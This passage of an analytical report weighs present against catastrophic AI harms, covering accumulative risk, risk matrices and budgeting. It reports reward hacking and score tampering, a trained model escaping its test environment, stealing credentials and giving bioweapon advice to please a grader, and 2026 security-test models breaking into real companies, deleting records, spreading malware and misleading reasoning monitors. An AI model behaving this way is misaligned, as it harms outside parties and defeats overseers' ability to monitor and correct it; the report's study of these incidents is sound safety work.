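Some present and catastrophic harms share causes. An AI system that cheats at its task or ignores signs that it is hurting someone can do limited damage today, and a more capable system with the same fault could do far more. Developers who correct that fault reduce both kinds of harm. But biased hiring and engineered pandemics have little in common, so no single test or remedy can prevent both. Present harms might also add up to a catastrophe, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

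### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

Most warnings about extinction describe what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her example of decisive risk is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom popularized. For accumulative risk, she imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040.

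| Stage | Decisive: the paperclip maximizer | Accumulative: the perfect storm |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence with orders to make paperclips | Many ordinary AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | It acquires computing power and money, which help it acquire more | Deepfakes destroy trust in news, surveillance silences dissent, and nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs disappear |
| Turning point | It controls factories and energy, and nobody can stop it | A cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents |
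| Result | It uses up everything on Earth, including people | Markets crash, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars |

If the accumulative route is realistic, fighting surveillance and disinformation is already work on existential risk, and people who fear extinction have a reason to care about these harms. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which quotes him, describes a related danger, that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles.

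But an accumulative scenario needs evidence for every step. Studies may show that deepfakes deceive people, but Kasirzadeh's scenario also requires that deception destroys trust across whole societies, that distrust turns a blackout into lasting disorder, and that the disorder never ends. Earlier civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

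The cyberattack is also an odd trigger for an accumulative scenario. Blackouts across three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and developers already test whether their models could help with such an attack.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual collapse include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or resent surveillance may organize against AI or refuse to use it, and either could stop the collapse. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and says researchers still have to find out when a society can no longer contain an escalating problem. But she doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and the lawsuits and calls for a pause in 2026 suggest that people won't simply put up with the damage. Jedlička isn't wholly reassured by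 this, because a major conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the financial crisis as a real example of weakness building up unnoticed. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a single shock could spread through the whole system. The crisis shows that the mechanism is possible, though it fell well short of an existential catastrophe. Vredenburgh adds that researchers still need ways to measure how vulnerable AI is making society. There is not yet a measure comparable to the banks' reserve figures.

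### From cheating to wider misbehavior

The evidence is better for a shared cause inside AI models. Reward hacking happens when a model earns high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests its program has to pass instead of fixing the program. The flattering version of GPT-4o had a similar fault, because it won users' approval without serving them well.

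Reward hacking usually leaves the user with a broken program or bad advice. It becomes a larger danger if a model that learns to cheat at one task also starts to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers had already seen models misbehave more broadly after training on insecure code, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests whether reward hacking has the same effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks and compared it with a version that hadn't learned to hack. Both versions scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. The researchers then tested for deception with three sets of material and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behavior. They also found that a pattern of internal activity they associate with a toxic persona had become stronger. An assessor who relied on the main test would have missed these changes.

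A year later, Qi, Wright and colleagues reported a much more serious effect in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat at. In simulations based on real incidents, the model broke out of its test environment, stole login details and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Elsewhere, it tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, it had never attacked a system without permission.

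The same habit can therefore lead a model to fake a test result or to help with a weapon. Qi and colleagues deliberately left the loopholes in, so their model shows what might happen if a developer made little effort to remove them. They also compared the model only with an earlier version of itself, which can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much extra training. A model trained for equally long on tasks without loopholes would be a better comparison.

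The model appeared aligned when it had no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was inclined to preserve itself or sabotage research. These results are somewhat reassuring about the power-seeking that MIRI expects, but they also show that a model with this fault can pass ordinary alignment tests.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer and fall of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had accidentally left internet access open. In Google's case, the fictional company also shared its name with a real one.

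| Model | What it did | Developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped when it realized they were real | No damage and no misalignment |
| A Meta model | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | A "misconfiguration" in testing; still investigating in August |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Misaligned; the most worrying case |
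| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized its target as a real company, but took user data and deleted records | Reckless |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real | Biased in how it read the evidence |
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | No worse than the other three, on a first look |

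In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, the company had revised this view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the outside systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

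Anthropic concluded that its models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, pursuing the exercise even when this could hurt someone. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff for an outside investigation.

Google, by contrast, doesn't consider Gemini's behavior misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google may be right, but Gemini's stopping is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns that researchers started from earlier points in the incident.

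These break-ins caused present harm. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, and outsiders installed Mythos 5's malicious software. The break-ins are also evidence about catastrophic risk. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours, often despite strong signs that their targets were real, and a more capable model with the same faults could do much more damage in that time. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

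But the evidence covers only some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. The models had instructions to attack something and lacked the safeguards of released versions, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a model would do this for an ordinary user. None of the models tried to gain power for later use.

Qi and colleagues suspect that reward hacking helped cause such incidents, mainly because their own model misbehaved in simulations of them only after it had learned to cheat. Anthropic's investigation only partly supports this, since it found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. So reward hacking might explain why the models acted recklessly, but not how they justified it.

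Human error also contributed, and one contractor's mistakes affected several developers at once. This resembles an early link in an accumulative chain, in which organizations that look independent all rely on the same supplier.

### Harms with separate causes

Many harms don't require an AI system to malfunction. In simulations with models from six developers, Anthropic (2026) separates harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from cases in which it acts on its own motives. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen may be doing exactly what its user wants, so removing every loophole from its training wouldn't prevent the harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

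A biased hiring tool can also work as its designers intended. It may accurately predict which applicants an employer would have chosen in the past, and so repeat that employer's prejudices. An auditor can look for this by comparing how the tool scores similar applicants from different groups. The results have no bearing on tests of whether a language model can help with weapons or knows enough biology to help start a pandemic, and vice versa.

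Kasirzadeh connects discrimination to existential risk by including discriminatory profiling among the pressures in her "perfect storm" scenario. But she accepts that some social risks have no existential implications. An auditor would need evidence for every later link in the causal chain before treating a biased hiring tool as a step toward extinction. AI ethics and AI safety also share research topics, such as explaining AI decisions, but two harms with different causes can require the same research method.

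### Would correcting human failings be enough?

Some critics find a common cause in people. Careless designers, overconfident users and self-interested regulators already contribute to present harms, and on this view AI couldn't cause a catastrophe without them. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In outline, it runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
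2. If that is true, people can reduce the risk by correcting the relevant failings.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI by correcting those failings.
4. They have good reasons to correct them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

The first premise fits the break-ins well, since Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. It is harder to defend as a general rule. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each act sensibly but whose results are dangerous when combined. A defender of the argument could reply that failing to foresee this is a human failing. But if every unforeseen harm counts as a human failing, the premise becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide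 what to correct.

The second premise is true only to a degree. Eliminating a failing that the danger depends on would remove the danger, but people rarely eliminate carelessness. They may also be unable to monitor a very capable AI well enough, however hard they try. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what models could do. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its staff had set up the test as they intended but hadn't anticipated what the agents would do.

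Hardly anyone would dispute the fourth premise. Secure test environments and honest reporting would be worth having even if nobody feared extinction.

The argument fails at the fifth point. People have to know which failings matter, and they may be able to learn this only by studying extreme scenarios. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because the company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one. Disconnecting the internet would have prevented these break-ins but left the models' faults in place. With a superintelligence, people might not get a second chance to discover what they had overlooked. Critics could still argue that studying takeover scenarios costs too much, but they would have to show that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

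### Which tests and reports serve both purposes

A test can serve both purposes when it measures a fault that causes harm on different scales.

| Test | What it can reveal about present harms | What it can reveal about catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|
| A task that a model can't complete without breaking the rules | Destructive shortcuts in ordinary work | Willingness to attack outsiders or escape controls |
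| Checks for reward hacking during training | Faked or useless results | A habit of pursuing high scores by harmful means |
| Stress tests of services that rely on AI | Likely outages | Failures that could spread from one service to another |
| Long-term studies of users | Dependence or isolation | Gradual loss of independent judgment, if the later links hold |
| Bias audits | Unequal treatment | Almost nothing |
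| Weapons tests | Very little | Help with a mass-casualty attack |

Testing individual answers can't replace a long-term study. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) raise a possibility to investigate: someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted, and though each reply may be kind and reasonable, over many conversations the person could find it harder to consider another explanation. If the person became isolated, the assistant might have contributed, or the person might have turned to it because they were already isolated. To find out, researchers would have to track assistant use and isolation over time and make suitable comparisons. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as harm, since some people who use AI companions report feeling less lonely afterward.

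Stress tests are useful because a fragile system may have no accidents until it is close to collapse. Central banks now test how a sudden shock would affect a portfolio, and Vredenburgh wants similar methods for the effects of AI on society. Similarly, a regulator that reviews AI systems one at a time may approve each because it adds little risk, even though the regulator would call for caution after reviewing them all together.

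Incident reports serve both purposes when they cover near misses and describe the model's actions as well as the damage. Finding the incidents can take a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records but overlooked a set that contained its fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as bad. Investigators also need a record of a model's actions, because its written reasoning can mislead them. New monitors that Anthropic tried out read this reasoning and missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had convinced them that nothing was real. Delays make reports less useful to everyone. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, Irregular notified developers in late July, and Google publicly confirmed the incidents in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

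A public register can include faults that haven't hurt anyone yet. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with a broad category for any "incident or hazard". One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (April 2026), covers an experiment in which AI agents discovered ways to hack their rewards. Developers can learn from such an entry before the same fault causes damage, but counting entries to measure harm would mix laboratory findings with real injuries. Even a complete register might give no warning of an engineered pandemic, because the first incident could be the catastrophe.

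## How can frequent harms and rare catastrophes be weighed in one assessment?

An assessor can weigh frequent harms against rare catastrophes by estimating how much of each the same budget would prevent. This works fairly well unless one of the harms is human extinction. So many lives are at stake that preventing extinction takes priority even if its probability is too low to estimate reliably. An assessment therefore also needs rules that protect people from smaller harms, and a way to address injustice, which death counts mostly leave out.

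### One list of harms

The first step is to list the harms. Two official lists, one international and one American, leave out different things.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments started after the Bletchley summit, covers eight risks from general-purpose AI. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the new one covers only "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced systems. It leaves the broader harms to others, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 appears in the notes to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

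The generative AI supplement to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, covers 12 risks for which there was already evidence. It leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

| Harm | International list, 2026 | American list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
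| Manipulation and disinformation | Yes | Yes |
| Fake or abusive images | Yes, with fraud and blackmail | Yes |
| False or unreliable answers | Yes | Yes |
| Overreliance on AI | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No |
| Lost jobs and wages | Yes | Mentioned, but not as one of the 12 |
| Bias | Dropped since 2025 | Yes |
| Privacy | Dropped since 2025 | Yes |
| Environmental damage | Dropped since 2025 | Yes |
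| Copyright and trade secrets | Copyright dropped since 2025 | Yes |
| Violent or hateful content | No separate entry | Yes |
| Faulty or untraceable components | No separate entry | Yes |

Only six of the 14 harms are on both lists. An assessor using only the international list would never score bias, and one using only the American list would never score loss of control. Either choice would settle much of the dispute over priorities before anyone had estimated a probability. Even the combined list has no separate entry for AI that directs military weapons or for the working conditions of people who label data.

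The combined list also counts some harms twice. NIST names some risks after their source and others after their outcome, so a fake nude image of a real person could count as both abusive content and a breach of privacy. An assessor can avoid this by recording each harm once, at the point where it reaches people, and listing its causes separately. Discrimination also looks like a smaller problem when it is split into separate entries for hiring, credit and policing, each with a lower score, than when it is a single entry.

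### How a risk matrix can put harms in the wrong order

Sætra and Danaher pair their risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, with two principles for responding to risks. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should reflect its level. Alignment means that an organization should consider its risks as a whole, so that its responses fit together. They give the example of a chemical company that has to deal with spills now and may eventually have to abandon its carbon-heavy business model. Different executives might raise the two problems, and a well-run company would work on both.

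Placing a risk on the grid doesn't commit anyone to action. An organization can tolerate the risk, treat it with safeguards, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could accept that the 2023 extinction statement describes a real risk and still tolerate it for now, while the pause letter of the same year called for terminating the activity temporarily. Transferring a risk may suit a company but does little for society, and insurance could not compensate anyone after extinction.

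The grid is easy to read, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The argument runs roughly as follows in Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009):

1. Give each harm a probability and an impact between 0 and 1, and multiply them to get its risk.
2. Join all the points on the grid that have the same risk. They form a downward curve, because a harm with twice the impact needs only half the probability.
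3. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across them.
4. Where a curve crosses the edge between two cells with different ratings, some harms in the lower-rated cell are larger than some harms in the higher-rated one.

For example, a risk matrix might divide probability and impact into equal thirds and give its lowest rating to every harm in the bottom third for impact. A harm with a probability of 0.95 and an impact of 0.32 would then get the lowest rating, although its risk (probability times impact) is 0.30. A harm with 0.35 for both has a risk of 0.12, but it would get a higher rating because it falls in the middle cell.

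Cox then worked out which ratings would at least be consistent. Every harm with the top rating should be larger than every harm with the lowest, a small change shouldn't move a harm from the lowest rating to the top, and harms of equal size should get the same rating as far as possible. Only one design for a three-by-three matrix with three ratings meets these conditions. It gives the lowest rating to the row for the least likely harms and the column for the least severe ones, and the top rating only to the cell for the most likely and most severe harms.

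This result means that if runaway AI belongs in the row for unlikely harms and discrimination in the column for less severe ones, both get the lowest priority. An assessor can avoid this problem by marking the axes in powers of ten, so that the bottom row no longer includes every probability down to zero. But if each cell covers a tenfold range of both probability and impact, the expected impacts of two harms in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 100.

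The errors are worst when likely harms tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, which is how many people see the harms of AI. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. Suppose that the probability and impact of every harm add up to 0.75, and that a two-by-two matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A harm with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is rated medium because its probability is high, though its risk (probability times impact) is only 0.065. A harm with a probability of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low, though its risk is 0.14. Every harm this matrix rates medium has a lower risk than every harm it rates low, so it always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

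Matrices are still popular. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people praise them especially when they have little or no data, and Bengio and colleagues report that some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. A matrix can be a useful agenda for a meeting because it puts both kinds of harm in front of the same people. But it is a poor guide to spending, even if every harm is in the right cell, because it doesn't show how much of the harm a given budget would prevent.

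### Tracing the path to each harm

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare disaster into steps. They work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor core, for instance, and how probable each sequence is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the method to AI. In outline, an assessor does the following:

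1. Look for hazards in the system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect.
2. Trace a path from each hazard to the people or institutions it would harm, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm.
3. Estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it.
4. Rate the severity of the outcome on a scale with six levels and its likelihood on a scale with nine.
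5. Write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model will be able to help design a dangerous virus, a 1% chance that someone will then misuse it, and a 2% chance that the misuse will start a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic. The assessor can see that halving any one of the estimates would halve the result, and colleagues who reject the result can point to the step they think is wrong.

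The same method works for harms that build up gradually, which an assessor can trace in the same form as a pandemic. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an AI system makes small, biased errors in medical diagnoses. The errors add up as more patients pass through the system, other hospitals adopt similar models, and doctors adapt their work to the results. Some groups end up with worse health care.

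Tracing the path also helps address one of Benthall's objections, that in many extinction scenarios the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and that someone might eventually create the virus without AI. If so, an assessor should count only the risk that AI adds, for instance by making the virus cheaper to design or available sooner. Better public health might also reduce the risk more than any change to the model.

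Wisakanto and colleagues still use a matrix. Their spreadsheet uses a table to assign each combination of severity and likelihood a risk level from 0 to 9. The likelihood scale is very coarse at its lower end. Seven of its nine levels cover everything from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a trillion, so some must span far more than a factor of ten.

Two of their other choices affect the balance between frequent and rare harms:

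- When an assessor finds several ways for one group of a system's features to cause harm, the group gets the highest risk level among them. This keeps a severe danger from disappearing in an average, but a hundred moderate harms then count no more than one.
- When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. That is sensible for a safety check. In a contest for money, though, it favors whichever harm people know least about, because a harm with good statistics has no high estimate to choose.

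They warn that a single figure for a whole system would hide important differences between risks, so they also sort the results into six kinds of damage, such as failing infrastructure, the breakdown of government and the erosion of society, and let users define their own categories. They also acknowledge that thorough assessments take a lot of time and expertise, and that nobody can easily check an estimate for an event that has never happened. Their spreadsheet was still in its first user tests when they published it.

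### How often harms of each size occur

A frequency curve, which engineers call an FN curve, plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N), without dividing them into cells. Its scales usually increase in powers of ten, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* explains, so one chart can cover everything from a single death to a disaster.

Three invented harms show how this works. Harm A causes 40 deaths a year for certain, in separate accidents. Harm B has a 1% chance each year of killing 5,000 people. Harm C would kill 10 million, and experts put its yearly chance anywhere between one in a million and one in 1,000. Multiplying deaths by probability gives the expected deaths per year, which are 40 for A, 50 for B and between 10 and 10,000 for C. Together they produce this curve:

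| Deaths in one event | How often an event kills at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 times a year |
| 5,000 | About once in 100 years |
| 10 million | Between once in a million years and once in 1,000 years |

The dispute over C affects only the far end of the curve, so people who disagree about it can still agree on the rest. A single total wouldn't show this agreement. It would fall somewhere between 100 and 10,090 expected deaths a year, with almost all of the difference due to C. According to Gexcon's *Societal Risk*, that total is the area under the curve if the scales are linear. On logarithmic scales, readers can't judge the total by eye.

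Two harms can have the same expected number of deaths but very different chances of killing many people at once. For example, 1,000 hospitals might each use software with a 1% chance a year of a failure that kills four patients. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have one each year, and about 40 patients will die. If the hospitals all rely on one model and would all fail together, there is a 1% chance each year of 4,000 deaths. The expected number is 40 a year in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm a health service. NIST warns about this kind of shared failure when many organizations use the same model for important decisions.

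The main difficulty is finding the data. Researchers who plot landslide risk can use records of past landslides and deaths, as a presentation from the research institute NGI describes. For AI, records might be enough for the left-hand end of the curve, where deaths are frequent. The right-hand end would have to come from estimates like Wisakanto and colleagues', and a smooth line through both could make guesses look like measurements. An assessor should draw the right-hand end as a band wide enough to show how much the estimates disagree.

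### What the same budget would prevent

A curve shows how large each harm is, but a government also needs to know how much its spending would reduce each one. Suppose the same budget could cut A by half, B by a fifth or C by a tenth.

| Harm | Expected deaths a year | Cut | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Half | 20 |
| B | 50 | A fifth | 10 |
| C | 10 to 10,000 | A tenth | 1 to 1,000 |

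B is larger than A, but the money does twice as much good when spent on A. Whether it should go to C depends on the disputed probability. The break-even probability is the point at which spending on C prevents exactly as many expected deaths as spending on A:

break-even probability = deaths prevented by the alternative ÷ (deaths at stake × share of the risk removed)

= 20 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.1) = 1 in 50,000

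Someone who thinks C has a chance of one in 1,000 and someone who thinks it is one in 10,000 disagree by a factor of ten, but both should spend the money on C. Someone who puts it at one in 200,000 should spend it on A. A disagreement changes the decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of one in 50,000, so the experts can concentrate on whether the chance is above or below that figure.

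The break-even probability also depends on how well the money works, which may be just as uncertain. If the budget would remove only a thousandth of the risk from C, the break-even probability rises to one in 500, which is above everyone's estimate, so the money should go to A. Safety measures can also backfire. If the project had a 60% chance of cutting the risk from C by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the average cut would be only 2%, and the break-even probability would be one in 10,000. A person can therefore be very worried about a catastrophe and still have a good reason not to fund a particular project against it. MIRI takes roughly this view of a crash program to make superintelligence safe.

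### When everyone is at stake

If C would kill all 8 billion people instead of 10 million, the break-even probability would fall to one in 40 million. All of the experts' estimates would then be far above it. Even someone who puts the chance at one in a million should spend the money on C, because that would prevent 800 expected deaths, compared with 20 for A.

Wisakanto and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning, arguing that decisions about global catastrophes depend on the size of the possible harm and whether it is reasonably plausible, rather than on a precise probability. That is correct when C would kill 8 billion, because the decision is the same across the whole disputed range of probabilities. But if C would kill 10 million, the argument is wrong, because the break-even probability lies inside that range and a better estimate could change the decision.

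The largest stake dominates because it can grow much faster than the evidence. Raising the assumed death toll from 10 million to 8 billion makes the break-even probability 800 times lower, but doesn't help anyone estimate such a small chance. If an assessor also counted the 10^23 future lives in Bostrom's argument, the break-even probability would be one in 500 billion billion. No study could show that the chance of a new kind of disaster is lower than that. Spending on A would then have to wait until nobody could find a useful way to reduce C.

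Putting C first can be right. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance each year that everyone would die, the expected loss would be 8 million lives a year, and a government that spent its money on preventing 40 accidental deaths instead would have its priorities badly wrong. The choice is harder near the break-even point because, as Wisakanto and colleagues accept, people find it hard to tell very low probabilities apart. Hardly anyone could produce evidence that the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10 million, Price's limit for an acceptable risk of extinction, rather than one in 100 million. Yet the whole budget would go to C under the first estimate and to A under the second.

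It would also be hard to check whether the money had worked. A government could count the accidents after a year of spending on A, but after a year of spending on C, the catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened, whether the program had removed a tenth of the risk or none of it.

### Limits, minimum protections and separate budgets

Engineers who set safety standards don't rely on expected deaths alone. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* sets out three tests for a risk: no one should face a disproportionately large danger, accidents with many deaths should be rare enough, and the cost of further protection should be proportionate to its benefits. The first two tests are limits, and only the third compares costs with benefits in a way that produces a break-even probability.

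A limit on each person's risk protects people whose high risk can be hidden by a total. If Harm A's 40 deaths are spread over 40 million users, each user has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year. If all 40 are among 4,000 vulnerable teenagers, each teenager's chance is one in 100. The total is the same, but few people would find the second case acceptable. Primatech's *understanding risk tolerance criteria* makes the same distinction for industrial workers, where a limit on individual risk prevents anyone from bearing an unfair share of the risk.

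A limit on large accidents can be drawn as a line on the frequency chart. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes the two lines that many industries use. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, those below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and those in between must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose the upper line for accidents with at least N deaths is 1/N a year. The limit is then one a year for single deaths, one in 5,000 for an accident the size of B and one in 10 million for C. All three harms exceed the limit, A by a factor of 40, B by a factor of 50 and C by a factor of at least ten, so a government would have to act on all of them, but it would need another way to decide how to divide the money.

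A steeper line is stricter about large disasters. With a limit of 1/N², one accident that kills 100 people counts as 100 times worse than 100 separate deaths. This extra weight may make sense if a disaster would also destroy hospitals, governments or other things people need to recover. But some of the public's extra concern may have a weaker basis: people accept that individuals come to harm every day, whereas many deaths at once are more newsworthy, according to Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*. Critics of extinction talk could fairly object if policymakers chose a steep line only because large disasters attract more attention.

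Someone also has to set the limits and check that developers keep to them. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. A limit of one in 10 million does little to constrain a company that can choose which risk estimate to compare with it.

Minimum protections, by contrast, set out what people are owed regardless of other risks. A government might require every chatbot to pass tests of how it responds to suicidal users, every hiring tool to pass a bias audit, and every advanced model to pass tests of whether it helps with weapons. Such rules don't depend on the estimate for C, and developers pay for much of the work. But they still cost money, and too many of them would leave nothing to spend on whichever harm turned out to be worst.

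With separate budgets, each class of harm has its own money. Suppose a government has ten equal budgets and C would kill 10 million people. Each further budget spent on a harm removes the same share of what is left, so the first spent on A prevents 20 deaths, the second prevents ten, and so on.

| How the government divides ten budgets | Expected deaths prevented if C's chance is 1 in a million | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
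|---|---|---|
| All ten to C | 7 | 6,513 |
| Three to A, seven to B | 75 | 75 |
| A minimum of one each to A and B, eight to C | 36 | 5,725 |
| Two to A, two to B, six to C | 53 | 4,734 |

The top two rows show what a government would do if it trusted one estimate completely and tried to prevent the most expected deaths. It would spend everything or nothing on C, depending on which expert it believed. The split in the last row does at least 70% as well as the best choice under either expert's estimate, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about C but have to share a budget.

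Expected deaths alone don't justify the split, though. A government that gave the higher estimate even a 3% chance of being right would prevent more expected deaths by spending everything on C. It needs another reason to defend a split. It might think it owes protection to people whom AI is already hurting, or it might distrust any method whose result depends entirely on one disputed number. Both reasons are respectable, but a split could prevent fewer deaths than spending everything on C, and the table shows how large the difference could be.

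Separate budgets can also leave some tests unfunded. Tests for reward hacking, for example, bear on both present and catastrophic harms, so each office could leave the other to pay for them. One solution is to fund such tests jointly before dividing the rest of the money. The split also needs regular review, because a sum that was generous when C looked improbable could be dangerously small a year later if C has come to look more likely.

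These remedies are most useful together. Limits and minimum protections come first because they stop a large enough stake from canceling everyone else's claims. The government can then compare the harms the remaining money could prevent. If the estimates all fall on one side of the break-even probability, it can act on the result, unless that probability is too small for anyone to estimate. If they fall on both sides, or the stake is so large that the calculation is no longer believable, separate budgets are a reasonable compromise.

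### Harms that resist counting

The calculations so far count only deaths, which leaves out most of what AI ethics studies. Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified women and the employer hires equally qualified men instead. The same number of people have jobs either way, so a simple total shows no loss, even though the tool harmed the women by discriminating against them.

Even deciding whether a difference between groups is a harm can be difficult. NIST points out that calling something a harm assumes a baseline that it makes worse, and that people can disagree about the right baseline for a disparity. For example, a medical system might help every patient but help white patients more. Nobody is worse off than they would be without AI, but black patients are worse off than they would be with a system that worked equally well for everyone. NIST concentrates on cases in which AI leaves someone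 worse off than no AI would, because those are harms on any view. An assessor who counted only those cases would miss much of what people mean by injustice.

One response is to ask how much weight the injustice would need to change a decision. Suppose the biased tool wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants a year, and the budget that would prevent 20 deaths from A could instead prevent half of these rejections. The two uses are equally good if one wrongful rejection is as bad as 1/5,000 of a death. People don't have to agree on an exact exchange rate, only on whether a rejection is worse than that. This at least makes the judgment explicit, whereas an assessor who leaves discrimination out of the total gives it a weight of zero without having to defend that choice.

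Some people will refuse to make the trade because they believe equal treatment is a right, which a government may not give up for a benefit elsewhere, however large. Using deaths as the common unit is also one of the political choices that Sætra and Danaher describe, because it favors harms that kill. For anyone who sees discrimination as a violation of rights, a minimum level of protection fits better than an exchange rate between discrimination and deaths. The law already works this way in many places, since an employer can't excuse discrimination by showing that it saved money for a good cause.

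Assessors can also report such harms separately, in words or in their own units, next to the expected deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues rate severity in several dimensions, including economic and environmental damage, and suggest using structured expert judgment for effects such as a loss of trust. Officials still have to choose between the options, but they can see, for example, that one saves more lives while another prevents more discrimination.

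People who fear existential risk also need this kind of reporting, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future without anyone dying. An assessment that counted only deaths would record no loss.

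## Can risks be assessed while experts disagree about extinction?

Risks can be assessed even though experts disagree widely about extinction. After two groups of forecasters studied the question together for eight weeks, their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100. But experts disagree less about smaller disasters, and governments can take measures that make sense under many different estimates. Some critics reject such assessments altogether because they think choosing which risks to count is already political.

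### How far apart the experts are

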